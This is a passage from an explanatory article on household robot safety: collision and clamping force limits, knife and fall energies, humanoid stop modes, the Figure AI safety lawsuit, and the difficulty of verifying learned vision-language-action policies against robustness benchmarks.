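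| Robot | Force on a clamped upper jaw | Compression of a clamped chest | Chest injury grade, 0 (none) to 6 (fatal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLR arm, 14 kg | 1,200 N | 14 mm | 0 |
| Small industrial robot, 54 kg | 2,200 N | 31 mm | 0 |
| Medium industrial robot, 235 kg | 5,100 N | 66 mm | 2 |
| Large industrial robot, 2,350 kg | 23,600 N | 228–245 mm | 6 |

The robot's weight made little difference when the head was free to move, but here it makes the difference between no injury and death. The upper jaw breaks at about 660 N, and every robot in the table, including the light arm, would break it at 2 m/s. At 1 m/s the light arm reaches roughly 600 N, which leaves very little margin.

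A light arm can also do harm while moving slowly. As an arm straightens, its joints gain leverage along its length, much as a person can push harder with a nearly straight leg than with a bent one. Close to full stretch, the hand barely moves, but the force it can exert rises towards infinity in theory. The DLR group calculated that if the arm trapped someone's head while straightening, it could break the upper jaw when still as much as 27 cm short of full stretch. A speed limit would not prevent this, because the hand is already moving slowly.

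Collision detection works much better when the force builds up gradually, because the arm has time to sense the resistance and reverse. In a full simulation of the arm, detection kept the force below the breaking point even at the worst contact position. Unlike a weak motor, detection depends on working sensors and software.

Factories limit clamping through their layout. DGUV advises integrators to design the workspace so that a robot can trap only hands and arms, and to give people a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. A home has drawers, door frames, sofas and kitchen counters, and nobody arranges them around a robot's reach. A person lying in bed or on the floor always has a surface behind them. It therefore makes sense to plan with the clamped speeds for a robot that moves freely among people and furniture.

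### Blades, points and edges

Limiting a robot's own motion does not limit the energy in a hot pan or a falling humanoid, and it gives poor protection against sharp objects. At a 2016 safety conference, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether it would be acceptable for people to work beside a "wimpy" robot handling a knife, as reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*.

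The force figures suggest that limiting force alone would not prevent a robot from stabbing someone. Haddadin and colleagues' review of forensic research reports that a knife needs an average of 76.5 N to pierce bare skin and 173 N to go through three layers of typical clothing. The sustained force limit allows a robot to press on a person's chest with 140 N, nearly twice the average needed to pierce bare skin. The pressure limit rules this out, but only if the engineer measures pressure with the knife in place. Contact area, and therefore pressure, changes with each object a robot picks up in a kitchen.

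Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, mounted a scalpel, two kinds of knife, scissors and a screwdriver rigidly on a robot and drove them into silicone and pig tissue. In the first test, a kitchen knife moved at 0.25 m/s towards a target 8 cm inside a block of silicone. Without collision detection, it went 35 mm deep and the force reached 220 N. The speed was exactly what the 2006 rule allowed, and the force was lower than the 280 N now permitted for a brief, blunt knock to the chest.

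According to RobAid's *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea*, most contacts in the experiments caused deep cuts or punctures that could have been lethal. Collision detection made the wounds shallower and in a few cases prevented penetration. Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen* reports that Haddadin, who led the study, offered his own arm to show that the system worked.

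Collision detection helps against a knife but not against a blunt blow, because a knife takes longer to injure someone. A knife moving at 0.25 m/s takes at least 140 milliseconds to sink 35 mm, many times longer than the force peak in a hard impact, so the robot can stop partway. The wound can still be too deep, however, and preventing a few wounds in a laboratory does not justify letting a robot use a knife near people.

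Edges can also injure someone at ordinary robot speeds, even when the body part is free to move. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) points out that the current ISO limits come from blunt contact and do not cover edges or points. To start filling that gap, the researchers used a pendulum to swing metal wedges, edges and thin sheets at pigs' feet in 1,080 collisions, with effective masses of 1.4 to 9.5 kg and speeds of 1 to 2 m/s. The feet hung on a second pendulum so they could recoil.

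The researchers recorded seven tendon injuries and 107 skin cuts, 80 of them at an angle of 70 degrees and 27 at 45 degrees. Together with earlier tests, this suggests that glancing blows do less damage than direct ones, so limits based on direct blows should be cautious enough when the body part can recoil. The results apply to people only roughly, because pig skin is 1 to 6 mm thick, while the skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 mm thick.

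### Children and frail adults

The limits were made for workplaces, and neither ISO/TS 15066 nor DGUV's guidance covers household robots. DGUV assumes qualified operators, a slip-resistant floor and no third person in the robot's area. It also tells integrators to keep the head and neck out of the robot's reach, which is feasible when a standing worker faces a robot on a table. In a home, a gripper at table height passes an adult's hip but may be level with a toddler's face, and the force limit for the face is about a third of the limit for the pelvis.

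The speed formula can be misleading for children. A child has less mass to push aside, so *μ* is smaller and the permitted speed is higher. If 10 kg of a small child's body moves with the chest, the formula allows the empty 14 kg arm to move at 0.87 m/s, compared with 0.73 m/s for the adult. A lighter body does recoil more easily, but the higher speed is safe only if a child's chest tolerates as much force as an adult's, and the Mainz study tested only adults.

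The bone data have a similar gap. Haddadin and colleagues warn that their figures for the upper jaw come from tests on human cadavers, vary widely, and do not apply to children or elderly people. Zanella and colleagues mention experiments that measured the energy needed to fracture infant skull specimens. Such tests can help rule out the worst injuries, but they cannot show how hard an impact must be to cause pain or bruising.

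If a robot knocks a frail adult over, the fall may be more dangerous than the impact itself. A brief push of 280 N on the chest is within the limits, and a healthy worker would probably just step back, but someone who walks unsteadily could fall and break a hip. DGUV's guidance requires that the robot not knock the operator over, but the table of limits has no separate figure for that. The force needed to knock a person over depends on their balance and on whether they saw the robot coming.

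A maker could respond by setting much lower force limits for homes. The 50 N limit for a Class I robot is below the adult limit for every part of the body, which leaves some allowance for weaker people. None of these studies measured how much allowance a two-year-old or a ninety-year-old needs, so any figure is still a guess.

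## Can a robot do household chores and stay low-power?

A robot's motors are equally strong whether a learned policy or a hand-written program controls them. Strong robot arms have existed for decades, but hardly any household would have paid engineers to program one for every cupboard and shirt. A policy that can learn many chores removes the need for this programming, which makes a strong general-purpose robot worth buying. Such a policy also gives weak robots a new way to do harm, because a robot that can turn on a hob or pick up a kettle can release far more energy than its motors supply.

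A low-power robot can dust, fold clothes and fetch small objects. Carrying heavy loads or helping someone out of a chair takes more strength than the contact limits allow. Limiting the robot's motors also does not reduce the danger of scalding if it spills a kettle of boiling water.

### The strength that chores need

To lift an object, a robot has to push up with at least the object's weight. A pot holding 5 litres of water has a mass of about 6.5 kg, so lifting it takes 64 N. A basket of damp laundry might be 8 kg, which takes 78 N. A 70 kg person weighs about 690 N, so a robot that bears a third of that weight while helping them stand has to supply 230 N. These are estimates from everyday weights, and a real lift takes slightly more force because the load also has to accelerate.

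An arm limited to 50 N, the maximum for the weakest class of industrial robot, could wipe a table or load plates into a dishwasher but could not lift the pot. Two such arms could lift the pot or the basket if they shared the load evenly. They could not support the person, which takes 230 N. That force is also well above the 140 N limit for sustained pressure on an adult's chest. The limit is meant for accidental contact, and a good helper spreads the force over the back and arms, so 230 N need not hurt anyone. But a robot this strong is no longer safe because of its weakness, so its control system has to protect the person it is holding.

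Two humanoids intended for homes already exceed the weak class. The masses, loads and speeds below come from their product pages, 1X's *NEO* and Figure AI's *Figure 03*, and the energies are calculated from these values.

| | NEO | Figure 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.68 m | 1.73 m |
| Mass | 30 kg | 61 kg |
| Load | carries 25 kg, lifts 70 kg | 20 kg |
| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Kinetic energy at that speed | 29 J | 44 J |
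| Energy released if its centre of mass falls 0.8 m | 235 J | 480 J |

NEO's arms can hold about 8 kg each, so each can push with at least 80 N. That force is above the limit for a face and below the limit for a chest. NEO can also lift 70 kg, the weight of an adult, presumably with its arms hanging nearly straight so that its legs and back do most of the lifting.

NEO's hands can also move at 8 m/s. If the hand and the part of the arm that moves with it have an effective mass of 1 kg, the ISO formula gives a speed limit of about 1.8 m/s for contact with an adult's chest. At 8 m/s the same hand carries 32 J, about twenty times the energy limit for a brief impact to the chest. So the software has to keep the hands far below their top speed whenever someone is within reach.

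1X reports a Head Injury Criterion below 250 for NEO, under the score of 650 that corresponds to a 5% risk of serious injury. 1X does not state how fast the robot was moving in the test or which part of it struck the head.

### Falling

A two-legged robot stores energy just by standing up. If a robot of mass *m* falls so that its centre of mass drops by a height *h*, gravity releases

*E* = *mgh*

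where *g* is 9.81 m/s². For a 60 kg robot and a drop of 0.8 m, that is about 470 J. The 14 kg arm from the German crash tests, moving at 1 m/s, has 7 J. The fall releases 67 times as much, and the robot's motors contribute none of it.

When a robot falls over, its head lands fastest. If the robot topples stiffly, like a uniform rod pivoting at its feet, its head hits the floor at √(6gh), or about 7 m/s, where h is the height of its centre of mass. Most of the crash tests went no faster than 2 m/s. The landing speed doesn't depend on mass, so the head of a lighter robot of the same height hits just as fast, but with less energy.

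How much of the 470 J reaches a person depends on where they are. A standing adult might be knocked aside and absorb only a little of the energy. A toddler on the floor would be clamped at high speed between the robot and a hard surface. The limits allow an adult's chest to absorb 1.6 J in a brief impact, and 1% of the fall's energy is about three times that.

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company that makes humanoids for warehouses and factories, acknowledges in *The Realistic Pathway to Home* that its robots still fall over. It considers this acceptable only behind barriers that keep workers away, and expects home robots to be lighter and smaller. Agility has a commercial reason to argue that homes should wait, since its customers are industrial. But its admission that its robots fall is more credible because it doesn't help sell them.

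### Why switching off is not a safe state

A robot vacuum can respond to almost any fault by cutting its power. A humanoid needs its motors to correct its balance many times a second, so without power its legs give way and it falls. A stiff body as tall as Figure 03, leaning at five degrees, takes little more than a second to reach the floor, so people nearby have almost no time to move.

An earlier version of Agility's humanoid robot Digit used a "category 1" stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this kind of stop keeps the actuators powered while the machine slows down, and only then cuts the power. Digit's power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

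This is sensible, but it gives up an advantage of the usual emergency stop, which cuts the power and so works even when the software has crashed. A category 1 stop on a balancing robot needs the battery, leg motors, balance sensors and controller to keep working for another second or two after something has gone wrong. If the fault is in one of those parts, the robot may have no safe way to stop. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control methods that tolerate falls and hardware failures among recent research trends.

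Agility's newest humanoid, the Digit 5, also reacts before anyone presses a button. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported in September that the robot detects people nearby with new sensors and AI algorithms, and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and audible warnings before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the system detects.

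Sitting makes mechanical sense because the robot lowers its centre of mass under control, which removes most of the height it could fall from. Once it rests firmly on the floor, it can switch its motors off. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes a partial shutdown, in which the robot recognises a person and powers off some of its parts. The arms could go limp, for instance, while the legs keep balancing.

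There is little evidence so far about how well this works near people. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but earlier models had to stay behind barriers. The Digit 5 is designed for industrial sites, where people approach along aisles. In a home, someone walking at 1.4 m/s who comes through a door two metres away reaches the robot in under a second and a half. A robot that sat down whenever a family member came near would get little done in a kitchen. It could not sit down while helping someone stand, and if it were holding a pan of hot oil, it would first have to find somewhere to put the pan.

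### Energy already in the home

Heating 1.5 litres of water from 20 °C to boiling takes

1.5 kg × 4,186 J/(kg·°C) × 80 °C ≈ 500,000 J

That is about a thousand times the energy of the falling humanoid, but a joule of heat does much less damage than a joule of impact. The 470 J that could break bones in a fall would warm the same water by less than a tenth of a degree. Still, a 200 ml cupful releases about 50,000 J as it cools from 95 °C to 35 °C, and if it spills on someone, they absorb some of that heat.

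Releasing this energy takes very little force. A full kettle might weigh 2.5 kg, and sliding it along a smooth worktop takes about 7 N. Turning a hob's knob takes less. A 2-kilowatt hob then gives off 2,000 J every second, so it releases as much energy as the fall in about a quarter of a second and continues until it is turned off. Even the weakest robot arm can do all of this, and the robot vacuum in the Kailua fire had no arm.

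Objects on a shelf also store energy. A nudge from a robot can knock off a 2 kg cast-iron pan, which hits with about 20 J if it falls a metre onto a child's head. A robot needs little strength to cause harm with household chemicals. Lifting a one-litre bottle of bleach takes about 10 N, and pouring it into an acidic cleaner releases chlorine gas.

An ordinary robot vacuum rarely gets near these hazards, because it stays on the floor and has no hands. A robot whose hand is controlled by a learned policy can reach most of them, whether or not the policy recognises the danger. Agility Robotics lists errors of judgement about moving heavy or hot objects among the problems to solve before humanoids enter homes.

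The robot also carries energy in its battery. NEO's holds 842 watt-hours, or about 3 million joules, six times as much as the boiling water. Only a fault such as overheating would release it dangerously, as has happened with much simpler robots.

The most dependable measure is to keep energy out of the robot's reach, following the first step in ISO 12100. If the hob has a lock the robot can't operate, it stays off whatever the policy commands, and a kettle filled with half a litre stores a third as much heat as one filled with 1.5 litres. With the hob locked, the robot can't cook, which may be a reasonable trade in a house with small children.

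### Designs that keep the robot's own energy low

Makers of home humanoids know about these problems, and several have partly addressed them in hardware. Each design reduces the energy of some accidents but makes the robot somewhat less useful.

**Tendon drives** move a joint by pulling a cord, as muscles do, so designers can put the heavy motors in the body instead of the limbs. Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details* reports that motors with very high torque for their weight pull NEO's tendons, and that 1X says this design makes the robot's movements gentle.

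The physics supports part of that claim. Most robot joints use a small, fast motor with a lot of gearing. A gear ratio of *N* multiplies the motor's inertia, its resistance to acceleration, by *N*² at the joint. With 100:1 gearing, a rotor with an inertia of 0.00001 kg·m² adds the equivalent of 400 grams at a hand half a metre from the joint. With a stronger motor and 10:1 gearing, the same rotor inertia would add only 4 grams. A light limb gives real protection because software reacts too late to soften a hard impact.

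It does much less against clamping, because that danger comes from how hard the motor can pull, and NEO's motors are strong. Tendons also stretch and wear. 1X rates NEO's drive for 2 million cycles at normal load but only 100,000 at three times that load. At a thousand cycles a day, the drive would last more than five years at normal load but just over three months at triple the load. A learned policy may help with stretching, since it can use camera images to correct for slack that would make a fixed program miss.

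**Soft covers** cushion a collision. NEO has a body of springy polymer lattice, and its maker describes the covered joints as pinch-proof. Figure AI's *Introducing Figure 03* describes foam of several densities at pinch points and textiles in place of hard machined parts. A cover with a stiffness of 25 N/mm, pressed against a forehead with a stiffness of 150 N/mm, makes the pair about seven times softer than the forehead alone. Under the ISO formula, the permitted speed rises by the square root of that factor, so it becomes about 2.6 times as high. The cover needs to compress by only 5 mm.

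Fingers need to be thin and firm to grip things, though, so the parts that touch people and objects most are the hardest to pad. Foam also gives little protection in a fall. If 3 cm of foam had to absorb the whole 470 J, the average force would be about 16,000 N, and the upper jaw breaks at about 660 N.

**A light body** reduces the energy of collisions and falls. Figure 03 is 9% lighter than its predecessor, so a fall from the same height releases 9% less energy. NEO weighs half as much as Figure 03, but its full 25 kg load brings the total to 55 kg. If robot and load fell 0.8 m together, they would release about 430 J, nearly as much as Figure 03 with empty hands. A light robot is also easy to pull over. Someone who pulls on NEO with 230 N while getting up applies a force equal to almost 80% of the robot's weight.

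**A wheeled base** is the most direct way to prevent a fall. A robot on a wide, low base stays upright with its motors off, so cutting the motors makes it safe, as it does with a robot vacuum, provided that brakes hold its arms up. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar wheeled machines and a bigger safety risk near people.

Wheeled robots can't climb stairs, an ability Figure AI advertises for its robot, and they cope badly with toys and rugs. They can also tip over if they reach too far. Suppose a 40 kg robot's wheels extend 25 cm from its centre. Ignoring the mass of its arms, a 20 kg load tips it over when held half a metre beyond the wheels. Makers can prevent this with a heavier base, but that would do more harm if it trapped someone against a wall.

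For a flat on one floor, a light arm on a modest wheeled base seems the best compromise. It could handle most tidying and laundry if it carried small loads. The hardest case is a frail person living alone in a house with stairs, who might benefit most from a robot strong enough to support them but would also be hurt worst if it fell.

### The Figure lawsuit

The strength of a home humanoid is already the subject of a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in federal court in the Northern District of California. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

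Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) describes the complaint in more detail. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced more than twenty times the force that causes pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a gash 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. According to the complaint, the company dropped a certification for its emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. Robotics and Automation News (2025) also reports his claim that executives "gutted" a safety plan he had prepared ahead of a funding round.

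Figure denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he had received a positive review and a raise only weeks earlier, and that Figure told him it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction. Figure's lawyers may point to his public post from June 2025 praising the company's "safety-forward approach" and its battery. As of early December 2026, no court has tested any of the claims at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

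The claim about force is physically plausible. If the pain threshold in the complaint is close to the 130 N limit for the forehead, twenty times that is 2,600 N, about four times the force needed to break an upper jaw. The 54 kg industrial robot in the German clamping simulations came close to 2,600 N, and Figure 02 was heavier, at about 67 kg. That doesn't establish that the tests gave the results Gruendel describes, let alone that executives ignored them. The allegation also concerns an older model than the one Figure now promotes for homes.

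Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, says the company will sell to consumers only after it has proved the robot safe and reliable. Figure 03's product page gives the robot's payload and speed but no contact force or head-injury score. Publishing such impact measurements would be a useful start, and Figure could do so without waiting for a trial.

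## What could be checked in a programmed robot that cannot be checked in a learned one?

When a robot's motors are strong enough to hurt someone, people's safety depends on the commands those motors receive. In a programmed robot, an engineer can trace each command to a written rule, and a few tests can cover every situation that the rule treats alike. Engineers can measure how often a learned policy succeeds, but they cannot yet predict what it will do in an untested situation by inspecting the policy itself.

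### One rule, from sensor to wheels

A robot vacuum must not drive off the top of a staircase. Many models have an infrared lamp under the front edge that shines at the floor, and a detector that measures how much light bounces back. Where the floor drops away, the reading falls. A simple version of the rule might be:

*If a sensor reads below 40 three times in a row, stop the wheels and back up.*

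Before building the vacuum, an engineer can use this rule to calculate how far ahead of the wheels the sensor must sit. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every 10 milliseconds and the vacuum moves at 0.3 m/s. Three readings take 30 milliseconds, during which the vacuum rolls 9 mm. If it then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs another 0.3² / (2 × 2) metres, or about 23 mm, to stop. The sensor therefore has to sit at least 32 mm ahead of the wheels. At twice the speed, the distance is 108 mm, so the old sensor position would no longer be safe.

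The rule also keeps testing manageable. Four sensors that each give a value from 0 to 255 can produce about 4.3 billion combinations of readings. But the program only compares each value with 40, so there are 16 cases, and an engineer can try them all. Tests at 39, 40 and 41 show whether the programmer put the boundary in the right place.

Engineers can also break parts on purpose, which they call fault injection. If they cut the sensor's wire, the reading drops to zero, as it would at a staircase, and the vacuum stops. A detector stuck at 120 is more dangerous because that reading indicates solid floor. To catch this fault, the program can switch the lamp off briefly between readings. If the reading still indicates a floor with the lamp off, something is broken and the program can stop the wheels.

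Finally, engineers can decide how reliable the stair function must be. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, defines the grades from *a* to *e* that apply to industrial robot arms. The designer picks a grade according to how severe the injury could be, how often people face the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. A vacuum that might fall down an empty staircase could need only *a*, while a 61 kg humanoid that might fall on someone would probably need *d*, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show that a design meets its grade, engineers combine the failure rates of its parts with the share of faults that checks like the blinking lamp would catch. They also review and test the software against a written specification. Makers usually certify vacuums under household-appliance standards instead, but the same reasoning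 applies to any function that engineers can specify.

### Where programmed robots still fail

A stair rule can work exactly as written and still give the wrong result, because it responds to reflected light, not stairs. A black rug absorbs infrared light, so a vacuum may treat it as a drop and stop at its edge. This is harmless unless the owner tapes over the sensor to get the rug cleaned. The industrial robot that crushed a man after misclassifying him as a box may likewise have had good rules for handling boxes.

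Programs also contain bugs, and rules can conflict. One rule may back the vacuum away from a staircase while another drives it forward, away from a wall behind it. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations, so even a readable program soon becomes too large to test completely. A programmed robot that did every household chore would have far more conditions.

When a programmed robot fails, engineers can usually find the rule responsible and change it, as Husqvarna did with the charging software that caused fires in its mowers. They can then rerun the old tests and compare the old code with the new to see what else has changed.

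Some newer robots combine the two approaches. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai et al., 2025) describes systems in which a language model writes a short program for each request. The program is easier to interpret than a network's output, but it may contain invalid operations or unsafe sequences of actions. Because the model writes a new program each time, no engineer reads it before it runs, so other software has to check it.

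### How a vision-language-action model is built

A VLA usually starts out as a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text to do things like answer questions about photographs. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that starts from Google's Gemma 3 model, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At this stage the model may be able to recognise a kettle in a picture, but it cannot move one.

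Next, developers collect demonstrations. A person operates a robot remotely while it records its camera images, its joint positions and the commands it receives, and someone labels each recording with a description of the task. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Microsoft Research Asia, used about 2.5 million robot recordings totalling 9,844 hours, about 70% of them simulated. Physical Intelligence also used videos of people doing chores and recordings of robots controlled by earlier models, including failures.

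Training then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. It maximises the average of

log *π*(*a* | *o*, *c*)

where *a* is the next short stretch of recorded actions, *o* is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors have just registered, *c* is the instruction and any other context, and *π* is the probability that the policy gives to those actions. The formula has no term for injury, heat or stairs. Those matter only as far as they affected what the operators did.

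There are two common ways for the trained model to turn its calculations into motion. In the first, described by the Physical AI Safety Institute, developers take the tokens (words or word fragments) that the language model uses least and make them stand for movements. If they divide a 10 cm range of hand movement into 256 steps, each token stands for a position about 0.4 mm from the next. The model then produces a movement the same way it produces a sentence.

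Other VLAs, including π0.7, add a separate network that generates the actions. During training, developers mix a recorded sequence of actions, *A*₀, with random noise, *ε*:

*A*τ = (1 − τ)*A*₀ + τ*ε*

Here τ runs from 0 (all recording) to 1 (all noise), and the network learns to recover the recording from the mixture. In use, the network starts with pure noise and refines it into a motion over a few steps, guided by the images and the instruction. So the same scene and instruction can produce slightly different motions each time, unless engineers fix the random numbers.

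In π0.7, this network has 860 million parameters and generates 50 actions at once, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer batch. Training prepares the model for delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so in the slowest case the robot would be acting on an image about 0.7 seconds old. A simple hand-written control law moves the joints to the positions the network outputs. Engineers can check that law thoroughly, but it will move an arm just as accurately when those positions are wrong.

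### Why there is no stair rule to inspect

An engineer who wants to know whether a household VLA will stop at the top of the stairs can read every parameter, but no single parameter or line of code means "stop at the stairs". If the robot does stop, it is because billions of parameters act together.

If the human operators always stopped at the top of the stairs, training will have favoured parameters that make the robot stop there too. It will have equally favoured parameters that make the robot stop at a banister or a change of carpet, if those appeared in the same recordings. Robots with either set of parameters would behave alike on the training data and differ only in a house with an open staircase.

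Engineers learn much less when they run the vacuum's tests on a learned policy. π0.7 can take images from four cameras, and each image has 448 × 448 pixels in three colours, or about 600,000 numbers. Nobody knows which of these images the policy treats alike, so stopping at one staircase is weak evidence that the robot will stop at the next. Engineers can cover a camera, but there is no written response to compare the result with. The reliability calculation in ISO 13849 doesn't help much either, because it relies on how often parts break, and a network can mistake a staircase for a dark rug while its hardware works perfectly.

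Physical Intelligence trains its model on recordings in which people have labelled mistakes and scored the quality of each attempt from 1 to 5. In use, the prompt always specifies a score of 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues found that including such labels improved performance considerably. The labels make good behaviour more likely, but they do not block a dangerous movement.

Part of the difficulty comes from the home rather than from learning. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of robots and other physical AI, point out that defining safe behaviour in a kitchen with a child in it is an open problem, because there are too many possible scenarios to list. A programmer would face the same problem, but would have to write down an answer, however incomplete, that other people could criticise.

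### The same task under changed conditions

Nobody can read the rule a learned policy follows, so the evidence about how it behaves comes from trials. The Physical AI Safety Institute puts typical success rates at 80 to 90% in controlled benchmarks. How well such a rate predicts performance in a home depends on how similar the test conditions were to the training data. Researchers have studied the effect of differences between the two by changing one condition at a time.

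*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, on picking up a Coke can in simulation. OpenVLA succeeded 76% of the time with the benchmark's own instruction but only 30.8% of the time with alternatives written by a language model. "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" worked, but "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can" did not, and the researchers found no clear pattern in the failures.

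The researchers also gave harmless instructions to a smaller model. When they told it to rotate a blue object ten degrees while keeping it in place, at least one object fell off the table. This showed that a filter for dangerous requests would not be enough, but the study gave only a few examples and no failure rate.

Two studies from October 2025 examined a wider range of changes. Both started from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects around a table. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that LIBERO tests models on the tasks they trained on, with objects shifted too little for a person to notice. A model can therefore score above 90% by repeating memorised movements.

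*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of those models under five of the changes.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
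| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, though some moved the camera to twice its original distance. Such a large shift would be rare in a home robot, which carries its cameras on its own body. The results for the arm's starting position are more worrying, because a robot that goes from one chore to the next starts each one in a slightly different posture.

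Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each condition and consistently found that pairs of changes reduced its success more than they would if their effects were independent. For example, if each of two changes alone leaves 80% of the original successes, independent effects would leave 64% when both apply. This matters in a new home, where the light, the layout and the objects all change at once.

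Zhou and colleagues in effect injected faults. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still went to its usual place and closed on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before. A programmer would normally write a check for a missing object or an unreadable command. Fei and colleagues also replaced all the camera images with black frames, and success fell almost to zero. But they measured only task success, so an engineer can't tell from the result whether the arm stopped or flailed.

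The scenes these models trained on often made the task obvious, so the models could do almost as well in training if they ignored the instruction. Ai and colleagues describe the same problem and report that π0.7 largely overcomes it. For instance, it can follow an instruction to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the dish bin, the opposite of what its training recordings show.

Broader training also helps with other changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting position was changed.

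By November 2026, the best scores were much higher. CogACT2 scored 99.4% on LIBERO and 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus, so a model can now handle most of the changes that made π0 fail a year earlier. It scored only 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO, though that was the highest score in Liang and colleagues' comparison.

An average like that can hide large differences between types of change. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) breaks down the LIBERO-PRO results for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. The model succeeded 96.4% of the time with reworded instructions and 86.5% with restyled objects, but only 26.6% when objects swapped places and 26.0% when the task changed. At least on this benchmark, the sensitivity to wording that stood out in 2024 has largely gone, but the model still usually fails when objects swap places.

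The same paper tested several methods of steering the policy towards better behaviour. The most effective one raised success to 45.6% with swapped objects and 52.1% with changed tasks, but lowered it to 84.1% with reworded instructions and 73.2% with restyled objects. An engineer who edits a vacuum's stair rule can show that its docking rule is unchanged, but an engineer who adjusts a learned policy in any way has to repeat the whole set of tests.

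A learned policy's limits are also hard to find by testing only the extremes. A programmed vacuum that stops for a 5 cm drop will also stop for a 20 cm one. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 model at three levels of difficulty for each type of change. Success fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera moved further, but rose from 72% to 81.5% as the researchers increased the disturbance from distracting objects. Part of that rise may be chance, but an engineer still could not safely assume that a policy that passes the hardest test will pass the easier ones.

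### New objects, new robots and new homes

Success rates drop similarly in trials on real robots. Liang and colleagues tested CogACT2 on a two-armed robot after training it on 64 hours of recordings from that robot. The robot picked up and placed familiar objects in 93.3% of attempts, and unfamiliar objects on unfamiliar tablecloths in 60.0%. When it also had to pass the object from one hand to the other, the rates were 90.0% and 46.7%.

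The robot also poured water from a kettle, completing the whole task 80% of the time. Once it had gripped the kettle, about 7% of its pouring attempts failed. The success rate does not distinguish between pouring nothing and tipping the water over the table, a difference that matters a great deal for safety.

A buyer can't assume that a policy that does well on one type of robot, such as a pair of table-mounted arms, will do well on another, such as a humanoid. *RoboColosseum* (2026) compared five VLAs on four types of robot, giving each model 100 demonstrations of each task. On the G1, a humanoid, none of the models completed any of the five tasks, and their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. The models' rankings also differed greatly from robot to robot, with an agreement score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

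Physical Intelligence has tested its models in homes that were not in the training data. Alt and colleagues credit π0.5's ability to work in new kitchens and bedrooms partly to its varied training mixture, 97.6% of which came from sources such as other robots, web images and hand-labelled steps. Ai and colleagues tested its successor, π0.7, in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, giving it three to six instructions in sequence, and found that it did much better than earlier versions. Across their experiments, success rates often exceeded 90% on tasks seen in training and were usually 60 to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

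The π0.7 paper says that with such a large and varied dataset, it is hard to establish which tasks are really new to the model. This is a serious problem for anyone checking the model's safety, because its developers cannot say exactly what its experience covers in the way that the designer of a stair sensor can state the conditions the sensor was built for.

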